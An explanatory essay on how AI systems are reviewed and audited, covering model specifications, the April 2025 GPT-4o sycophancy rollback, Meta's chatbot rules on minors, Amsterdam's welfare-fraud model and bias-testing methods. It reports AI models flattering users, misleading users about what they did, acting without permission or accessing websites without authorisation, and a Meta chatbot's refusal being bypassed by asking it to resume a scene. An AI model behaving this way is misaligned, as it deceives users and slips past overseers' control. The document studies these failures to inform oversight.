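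Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete for many automated decisions, is more mechanical. Officials answer roughly a hundred questions about the project, decision, data and planned safeguards. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A system just inside level III can therefore drop to level II because of safeguards that officials say they will put in place. The fixed scoring makes departments easier to compare, but it relies on officials to describe their own project accurately.

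Value sensitive design starts earlier, while designers are still deciding what to build. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed it since the 1990s. Designers identify the people a technology affects and the values at stake, study those people directly, and examine how particular features support or obstruct those values. They have to consider indirect stakeholders, people who never use the technology but are affected by it. In one project, the researchers gave workers in windowless offices a large screen that showed live video of a public plaza. They also questioned people walking through the plaza, some of whom disliked being on someone's screen. The researchers would have missed this objection if they had interviewed only the users, the office workers. The method is less helpful when groups like these want incompatible things.

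An ethics board makes designers explain a project to people who aren't building it. Raji and colleagues model theirs on the boards that protect volunteers in medical research, and they want it to include varied viewpoints and record its opinion of each proposal. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) describes one at Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology start-ups. Such a board is only partly internal, because its members should not be employees of the company under review. They still need access to the company's documents, data and code, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary. If a board can only advise, the company may launch the project despite the board's objections.

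### Written intentions for language models

The intended use of a photo booth fits in one sentence, but people use a chatbot for almost anything, so its developer needs a much longer statement of how it should behave. OpenAI first published its statement, the Model Spec, in 2024. It includes firm rules that users can't override, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that they can override. For example, users can generally have the chatbot insult them for fun if they ask.

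OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". The Spec's writers usually aim for behaviour zero to three months ahead of the current models. OpenAI says models fall short because training may lag behind a new version of the document or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

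In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now rests on five values for the model: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices and acting with care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules and admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

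Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote with contributions from several Claude models. It sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic says it uses the document in training, but that Claude may not always live up to it. The document is written mainly for Claude, whereas the Model Spec is written mainly for people.

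These documents help a reviewer tell whether a behavior is a mistake or a policy. In one example in the Model Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and the disapproved one starts by demanding an ethical justification. A reviewer who objects to the chatbot's help with such a plan therefore knows that they disagree with OpenAI's choice, and that retraining the model to follow the document better would not resolve the objection.

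Some of the commitments also concern motives. OpenAI says, for instance, that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Two companies with different motives could produce the same answers, much as the two lenders produced the same scores. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes developers follow, and checking a commitment about motives requires a good deal of evidence about processes.

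### Testing models against their makers' documents

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models followed such documents. It started from the modest requirement that a company's model should satisfy the company's own rules when another copy of that model is the judge. The test used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from an earlier Anthropic constitution and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot.

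For each statement, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate scenarios and turn them into prompts. One statement called for rational optimism, so a scenario might involve a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand. They then collected answers from sixteen models from six developers and used a judging model to assess whether each answer complied with the statement.

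When each company's model judged answers from that company's own models, Anthropic's answers complied with its rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. A model that misunderstands a rule could break it and then approve the result, but average scores from all three companies' judges were similar. The comparison between companies is weaker evidence because each was judged against different rules, and Google's were several years old and written for another chatbot. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the figures don't estimate how often violations occurred in ordinary use. All of the models are now old.

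One of the most useful results concerned the wording of a rule rather than a model's behavior. OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm required the assistant to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the statement was badly worded, since CPR might prevent the harm. A design reviewer might have found the same flaw by reading the rule with a real emergency in mind.

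OpenAI has since run its own version, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 prompts with the help of models, covering 225 points in the Model Spec as it stood before the October reorganisation. A researcher reviewed each prompt and a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed only if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

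Some of the improvement is an artefact, because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. The model with the highest score was also the grader, which may have raised its score. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests that don't try to trick the model, and that the totals count trivial and serious lapses equally. Still, an internal reviewer could use the results for each part of the document to decide where to look more closely.

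### Whether principles are too vague to review against

Critics object that principles such as "justice" or "act with care" are too vague to support a review. Two people can accept the same principle and disagree about every design, and a company can choose whichever interpretation suits it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the vagueness but argue that, without universal standards, a company's declared principles still give its auditors objectives to work toward.

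Morley and colleagues reply that the objection misunderstands what principles are for. Nobody criticises a country's constitution for failing to regulate medical appliances, because more specific laws do that. Ethical principles likewise need more specific guidance to supplement them. Digital Catapult's framework, for example, translates "justice" into a commitment to promote diversity, equality and inclusion, and then into the question of whether a start-up has a process for finding out if its product could harm the rights of individuals or groups. A reviewer can check whether such a process exists, but that doesn't show that the process is good.

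OpenAI also compares its Model Spec to a constitution, and says constitutions need something like case law. It wants each rule to be specific enough that if one reader writes an answer to a realistic prompt, another can tell whether the answer follows the rule. Worked examples are supposed to settle the difficult cases. For instance, where warmth conflicts with honesty, the Model Spec rules out white lies that amount to flattery. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers, and so give little help where the values really conflict.

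Anthropic defends generality more directly. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules. The CPR case gives that argument some support, since the judges went wrong by applying narrow wording too literally. But broad principles leave outsiders with less to check. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's earlier approach for not specifying the intended behaviour when values conflicted. Research that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests that such gaps matter in practice. When its researchers gave models scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values, the models diverged in many cases. The researchers argue that unclear guidance sends mixed signals during training.

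OpenAI's two-reader standard would work for other products too. Company X could give two auditors its justice principle and the smile detector's error rates, and ask each separately whether the gap between groups is acceptable. If they disagree, the principle is still too vague for this decision, and someone with the authority should set a maximum acceptable gap and record the reasons, so that critics can dispute both.

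Morley and colleagues, writing in 2021, note that many tools of this sort can detect bias in a dataset but don't help anyone fix it. They add that developers can pick the tool whose definition of fairness is most convenient, or use a tool once and forget about it. At the time, there was little evidence that using any of these tools made AI systems easier to govern.

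## What internal review finds and what it misses

Product teams often learn about ethical problems from people outside the company. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed another 267. Many interviewees' teams had first heard of a serious fairness problem from a customer complaint or a news story. About half the survey respondents said their team had found a possible fairness problem, and most of the rest suspected their product had one that nobody had noticed.

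One interviewee worked on software that had to recognise celebrities. The team could easily tell whether the software identified Beyoncé correctly, but if good pictures of a Taiwanese star were missing, nobody on the team knew what the star looked like.

Teams have tested more since then, but the difficulty remains. Madaio and colleagues talked to 33 practitioners at three technology companies about comparing a system's performance across groups of people (*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, 2022). The practitioners struggled to decide which groups to compare, had little contact with the people in them, and were under pressure to put paying customers first.

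People usually explain such misses by saying either that insiders share the designers' assumptions and so never think to look, or that insiders see the problem but someone senior overrules them.

### A problem with no test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's review.

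The review included automated tests of the model's skill at mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also chatted with it at length, in what the company called "vibe checks", to judge whether it behaved as the Model Spec intended. Safety tests mostly checked whether it would help malicious users or give bad answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

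The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy never came up explicitly. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers studying related problems, but its launch process had no test for it. Whoever made the decision therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease, and went with the test results.

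The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that rule into a measurement. It is therefore not obvious that a new principle or a more diverse ethics board would have helped.

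The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test counted those same ratings. A model that had learned to win users' approval would tend to do well on the test whether or not its answers helped them. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but this overlap seems the most likely reason. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

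OpenAI did not say how often its testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out fine, so outsiders can't judge how strong a warning this one was and could easily be too hard on the people who approved the launch. The company itself concluded that it had made the wrong call. It added sycophancy tests and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and users liked the model. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

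### A problem written into the rules

OpenAI's model broke the company's rules. Meta's chatbots could behave badly with children and stay within theirs.

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so the limit was evidently deliberate. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

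Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also admitted that Meta had not always enforced those policies.

If Stone is right, several departments and an ethicist signed off on rules that contradicted company policy. That could happen in a document this long, particularly if each department read only its own part. If he is wrong, the reviewers knew what they were approving. Either way, checking a chatbot against the standards would not have revealed the problem. Senator Edward Markey complained to Meta that it had not revised the standards until the press exposed them.

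Meta kept other passages after Reuters asked about them, at least at first. One made an exception to a ban on hate speech, allowing the chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, was puzzled that Meta would allow this. She pointed out that a platform letting a user post such material is different from a company's own product writing it.

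Other people at Meta had seen the danger to children well before this. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes staff emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to making romantic AI characters under 18 for adults to talk to, which he didn't think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the company's AI companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

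Two employees discussed parental controls in March 2024. One wrote that staff had pushed hard for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision.

New Mexico chose which documents to file, and Zuckerberg wrote none of the ones it cited. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even this selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic characters. One message from February 2024 does attribute roughly those views to him, but according to a summary of a meeting later that month, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and for racier conversations for adults. The files are fairly good evidence that someone overruled safety staff about parental controls, but much weaker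 evidence that Zuckerberg wanted children to have sexual conversations with chatbots.

After hearing about the internal concerns, Wall Street Journal reporters tested the live product in hundreds of conversations over several months for *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). When they began, in January 2025, Meta's main chatbot would take part in sexual role-play with accounts that gave the user's age as 13. It often refused at first, but the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

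Meta called The Wall Street Journal's testing manipulative, and so manufactured that the use it depicted was "hypothetical". This is a reasonable objection about frequency, because conversations in which adults try to provoke a failure can't show how many teenagers ran into one. But Meta's own staff had reached many of the same conclusions. One employee had written that the chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts during red-teaming, even if the tester claimed to be 13. Meta changed the product after the Journal shared its findings, and stopped minors' accounts from using the main chatbot for sexual role-play. The reporters mostly added pressure, since the company already had the information.

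An earlier test had led Meta to loosen its chatbot's rules. At a hacking conference in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was far harder to provoke than its rivals' but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious, according to people familiar with the episode, and the company began allowing explicit content in romantic role-play. Meta's spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

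Meta does sometimes act on what its testers find. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports red-team results from June 2025 that came out at the New Mexico trial. The product broke Meta's content rules in 66.8% of tests about child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those about sex crimes, violent crime and hate, and 54.8% of those about suicide and self-harm. Meta replied that the results were why it never launched the product, and that it runs tests to find such problems.

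On that account, high failure rates in red-teaming are evidence that the review works. But the defence covers only this product. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who testified for the state, concluded from internal documents that Meta had released other chatbot features without proper testing, according to MLex's *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

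Meanwhile, Meta was changing how it reviews products in general. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) describes a plan, based on internal documents, to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new or complicated ones. But NPR reported that Meta had considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

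Automated review may well be more consistent than a tired committee, and it might have spotted a passage on page 150 of a document that contradicted policy. It would have done little about the refusal of parental controls, because Meta's staff had already identified that risk and recommended a safeguard. Like Canada's questionnaire, it also relies on people to describe their own project accurately. Having fewer people read proposals also leaves fewer who can object to them, or put objections in writing that a court could later find.

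### A careful review and a disappointing system

The city of Amsterdam did much of what critics wish Meta had done. Its model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might contain mistakes and sent them to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than the city's caseworkers.

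Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using results from tests that the journalists designed and the city ran on its own data. (Lighthouse had investigated similar systems elsewhere. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.)

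Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The 15 did not include gender, race or any other characteristic that discrimination law protects, but the designers knew that some could act as stand-ins for these characteristics. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

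Whether the original model was biased, and against whom, depended partly on the question:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
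| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations cause the harm and each group should therefore bear an equal portion of them.

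That choice leaves the false positive rate unequal between the groups. This rate is the false positive share divided by the share of applicants who have nothing to investigate. The figures in the table imply that about 53 in every 100 Dutch applicants and 40 in every 100 others had nothing to investigate. Suppose the city had achieved its aim, and the model wrongly flagged 14 in every 100 applicants from each group. A Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would then have a 26% chance of being flagged (14 out of 53), compared with 35% for a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate (14 out of 40). While the groups differ in the share of applicants with nothing to investigate, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise both measures.

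The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. Before the correction, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. Afterwards, the two groups' rates were nearly equal. However, full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew.

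People whom the system would assess also objected. The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. No bias test could settle whether the city should use an algorithm to single out people on benefits for suspicion, even one that spread its mistakes evenly. An account of the project on openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, describes citizen participation as crucial to the development phase, but the council's opposition was evidently not decisive, since the city went on to a live pilot.

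By then, the City of Amsterdam was confident in the model, claiming in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that it treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. According to a feature on the Pulitzer Center's site, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was proud of the system and thought the early results had vindicated the approach.

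From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. Its main effect was to increase the number of investigations, and it was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

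More than half of the past cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits, so a threshold that suited the training data was probably too low for real applications. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The training labels depended on caseworkers' subjective judgement, which probably contributed, and three months of applications may have been too few to give stable figures for each group.

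The city announced in late November that it would shelve the system, and in April the city council agreed. The city's review had failed to predict how the model would behave, but the city deserves credit for writing down what would count as success, measuring the result and stopping. Some applicants faced needless investigations during those three months. The city might have spared them by first running the corrected model silently on new applications, as it had done with the original.

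### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 an internal review stopped a product before any customer used it. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

It had got worse in two ways, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These faults are more serious together, because a user who doesn't know what an agent has done can't easily tell when it has gone too far.

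In a statement quoted by Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and making sure it doesn't give up lazily at the first obstacle. The greater persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra useful was therefore closely related to what made it risky. A review that measured only how many tasks the model finished would have counted much of this persistence as progress.

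The contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for the relevant fault and didn't usually block a release over deception. Seventeen months later it had tests for both faults and acted on the results, at some commercial cost. It had promised to do this after the GPT-4o failure, although one decision can't show how reliably it keeps the promise.

The circumstances also made caution easier. OpenAI had recently disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A company under that much scrutiny has good reasons of its own to hold back a model that might cause another incident.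 Under less scrutiny, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

Jain compared the new model with the previous one. This is a sensible way to notice deterioration, and much easier than agreeing on how much deception is acceptable. But it provides little evidence about whether the previous model, which customers were already using, was good enough.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is about authority, so it would apply even if OpenAI's tests were excellent.

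OpenAI also put an erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely that year after employees and investors raised concerns about emotional dependence and about minors seeing explicit material, according to Business Today (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The employees' concerns resembled those of staff at Meta.

### Blind spots and overruled warnings

A company's files from before a launch can help distinguish between the two explanations for what internal review misses. If insiders share the designers' assumptions, the files should contain no trace of the problem, but if managers overrule insiders, the files should contain warnings.

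Meta is the clearest case of internal reviewers being overruled. Its safety staff identified the problem, proposed specific safeguards and lost at least some of the arguments. The approval of the content standards complicates this a little, because some reviewers must have either accepted the rules or not noticed what was in them. In a company of that size, some people could easily have objected while others approved.

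Internal review partly caught the problem with GPT-4o. The testers sensed a fault but didn't name it, and the people deciding whether to release the model gave more weight to the good test results. If one of the testers had written "this model is sycophantic, and the Model Spec discourages that", those results would have been much harder to rely on. A test for sycophancy would have identified the problem even though the testers didn't name it.

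Amsterdam fits neither account well. The city's staff looked hard for bias, found it and tried to remove it, but nobody seems to have foreseen that the corrected model would be biased in the opposite direction. More diverse reviewers or braver managers would probably not have foreseen it either, since the evidence didn't exist until the model was used on new applicants. Shared assumptions may have mattered more in the dispute over whether to build the system, but the city had brought in people who didn't share them and went ahead over their objections.

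Interviews give some support to both explanations. The team that couldn't recognise a Taiwanese celebrity had a real blind spot, and so do teams that learn of problems from the news. Other workers notice many problems themselves. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues asked 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns they had identified in their own work, and interviewed 21 people. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them because of insecure jobs and their employers' incentives. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, found that staff whose job was AI ethics also struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and numerical targets, and took personal risks when they raised problems.

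In the best-documented scandal here, insiders noticed the problem and were overruled, so the claim that they miss problems mainly because they think like the designers looks too simple. This doesn't show that overruling is the more common failure, because an overruled warning leaves emails that a court can obtain and a frustrated employee who may talk to a reporter, while a blind spot leaves no record. People who agree to an interview about ethics may also be more alert to such problems than their colleagues. When a review succeeds, with a feature dropped or a dataset fixed before launch, the public usually never hears of it, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the cases that reach the press.

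The two failures need different remedies. Reviewers from other backgrounds, or a longer list of tests, may help with a blind spot. They would have done little for Sinha, who needed the authority to stop a launch or a superior who would listen. A company could find out which failure is more common by recording each reviewer's objections and the replies before a launch, then checking that record whenever a problem turns up later.

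## How outsiders test a system's behaviour

Outsiders seldom see a company's record of objections, but they can usually use its product. The Wall Street Journal's reporters learned a good deal about Meta's chatbots by opening accounts and talking to them. Researchers use five main designs to do much the same thing more systematically.

| Design | What the testers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
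| Paired inputs | Send two inputs that differ in one trait, such as the applicant's name | Whether that trait changes the output |
| Test accounts | Open accounts, pose as users of a chosen kind and record what they get | What the finished product does for such a user |
| Labelled benchmark | Send cases to which they already know the right answers | How often the system is wrong, and for whom |
| Donated records | Collect conversations or results from real users | What the system did to those people |
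| Simulated conversations | Have a person or a model play a user for many turns | How the system's behaviour changes over a long exchange |

An audit can combine several of these. For example, a tester can send paired inputs from test accounts.

### A paired test from question to conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hiring screener rejects applicants more often when their names suggest they are Black. She has a trial account, and the screener labels each application "advance" or "reject". Before sending any applications, she writes down which comparison she will make, so she can't later pick the most striking result.

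The auditor then collects real job adverts, writes a plausible CV for each and makes two copies, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, with four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two CVs in each pair had matching education, work history, age and gender, and the names were drawn at random from lists economists had used in earlier studies of employers.

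Next she has to decide how many applications to send. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of applications in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rejection rates she wants to be able to tell apart. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level. At 5% it is 1.96, which means that if names made no difference, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The value of z₂ depends on the power. At 80% it is 0.84, which means that if the rates really are p₁ and p₂, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time. To tell a 10% rejection rate from 15%, she needs:

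n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

So she needs about 680 applications with each kind of name. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 10% versus 12.5%, would take about 2,500 with each.

This formula is for two separate sets of applicants. Sending the same CV under both names usually works better, because most CVs get the same answer either way and only the pairs that get different answers show whether the name matters. If 7 pairs in 100 get different answers, six favouring the White name and one favouring the Black name, the gap is still five percentage points, but about 210 pairs would be enough to detect it. She can't know beforehand how many pairs will get different answers, so 680 is a safe number to plan for.

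Suppose an auditor sends a screener 700 pairs of applications, each pair with one White name and one Black name. The screener rejects 70 of the applications with White names and 105 of those with Black names. In 42 pairs it rejects only the application with the Black name, and in 7 only the one with the White name. If names made no difference, each of those 49 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a million.

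She can conclude that the names changed this screener's decisions on CVs and adverts like hers when she ran the test. She hasn't learned why. She also doesn't know how many real applicants lost a job because of it, since employers may ignore the screener's advice.

The name tests of language models surveyed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) have given mixed results. In one test with over 750,000 prompts, the models' hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. But when Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. (Without a correction, 36 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about two false positives even if names had no effect.) Asking for a ranking of candidates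 instead of a rating changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did. A tester should therefore ask for whichever one employers use, and be cautious about generalising from one model or one form of question.

### What counts as a comparable pair

Two inputs are comparable if they differ in the trait the tester cares about and in nothing else that could reasonably affect the answer. Such inputs are hard to write because a first name, for example, may also suggest someone's age or class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gave men and women in each racial group the same surname, so that differences in surname would not affect comparisons between genders.

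Age is especially hard to test for. A typical applicant of 60 has worked for decades longer than one of 30. If the tester gives both of them ten years' experience, the older one seems to have a long unexplained gap, but if she fills the gap, the two CVs differ in experience as well as age. Neither pair isolates age perfectly, but she can try both and see whether the system favours the same age group each time.

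Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found pairs of texts that differed in more than dialect in a dataset earlier researchers had used to test language models for bias. The dataset matched tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard American English by paid online workers. The workers were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often removed swear words without being asked. A model that reacted badly to the original tweets might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

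One useful check is to make changes that shouldn't matter. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) includes tests that swap numerals and invented strings as well as names. If swapping one meaningless string for another moves a score as much as swapping a White name for a Black one, the system is probably sensitive to small edits in general.

The same paper warns against counting every test as an independent sample. Its main experiment combined 120 pairs of names with 33 professions and 14 profile templates to make 55,440 tests, but far fewer independent samples, since an odd phrase in one template would affect 3,960 tests. Likewise, if the researcher with the hiring screener used the same White name and the same Black name in all 700 pairs, she would mostly be testing those two names.

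### Repeated runs and the real product

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers on different occasions. If a screener built on one can advance a CV and later reject the same CV, the two CVs in a test pair can also get different results by chance.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* by putting each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times. In the chat products, two runs of the same question agreed 94.8% of the time on whether the answer was right. At that rate, about 36 of 700 pairs of CVs with *identical* names would get different results. These chance differences should fall evenly in both directions, so they are unlikely to create a false appearance of bias in a large test, but they make a single pair of screenshots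 on social media nearly worthless as evidence. Repeating each input shows the tester how much of the variation is noise. It doesn't replace testing more cases, because a hundred runs of one CV show only how the system treats that CV.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied where to test. Researchers like to use a company's API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model, because they can automate it. Ordinary users see the chat product, which may add hidden instructions, filters and tools. Wang and colleagues opened new test accounts, turned off memory and personalisation, started every question in a fresh browser, and sent it through the API and the chat product within seconds of each other.

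The API's scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than the chat product's over nine benchmarks. On one that measures social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%). Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that OpenAI serves exactly the same model by both routes, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, an auditor who had used only the API would have wrongly told ChatGPT users that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the less biased of the two.

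### A shopping assistant and six kinds of English

Harvey and colleagues used paired inputs to test whether Rufus, the chatbot in Amazon's American shopping app, works less well for people who write in dialects that already attract discrimination.

Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, starting with questions that Amazon had published as examples, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A program based on linguists' records rewrote the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also made versions in lower case, without punctuation, or with typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and style. They typed the prompts into the app from a new account and cleared the history after each one. Rufus kept giving the same answer to the same prompt, so they sent each only once.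 They then marked every response by hand as unsure, incorrect or neither.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. Much of the trouble came from questions that left out "is". Rufus got 25 of 36 prompts (69%) wrong when they were phrased like "This jacket machine washable?", compared with 6 of 108 (6%) when they were phrased like "Is this jacket machine washable?" Without "is", it searched for other jackets instead of answering. Leaving out "is" in such sentences is a regular feature of both African American and Singaporean English.

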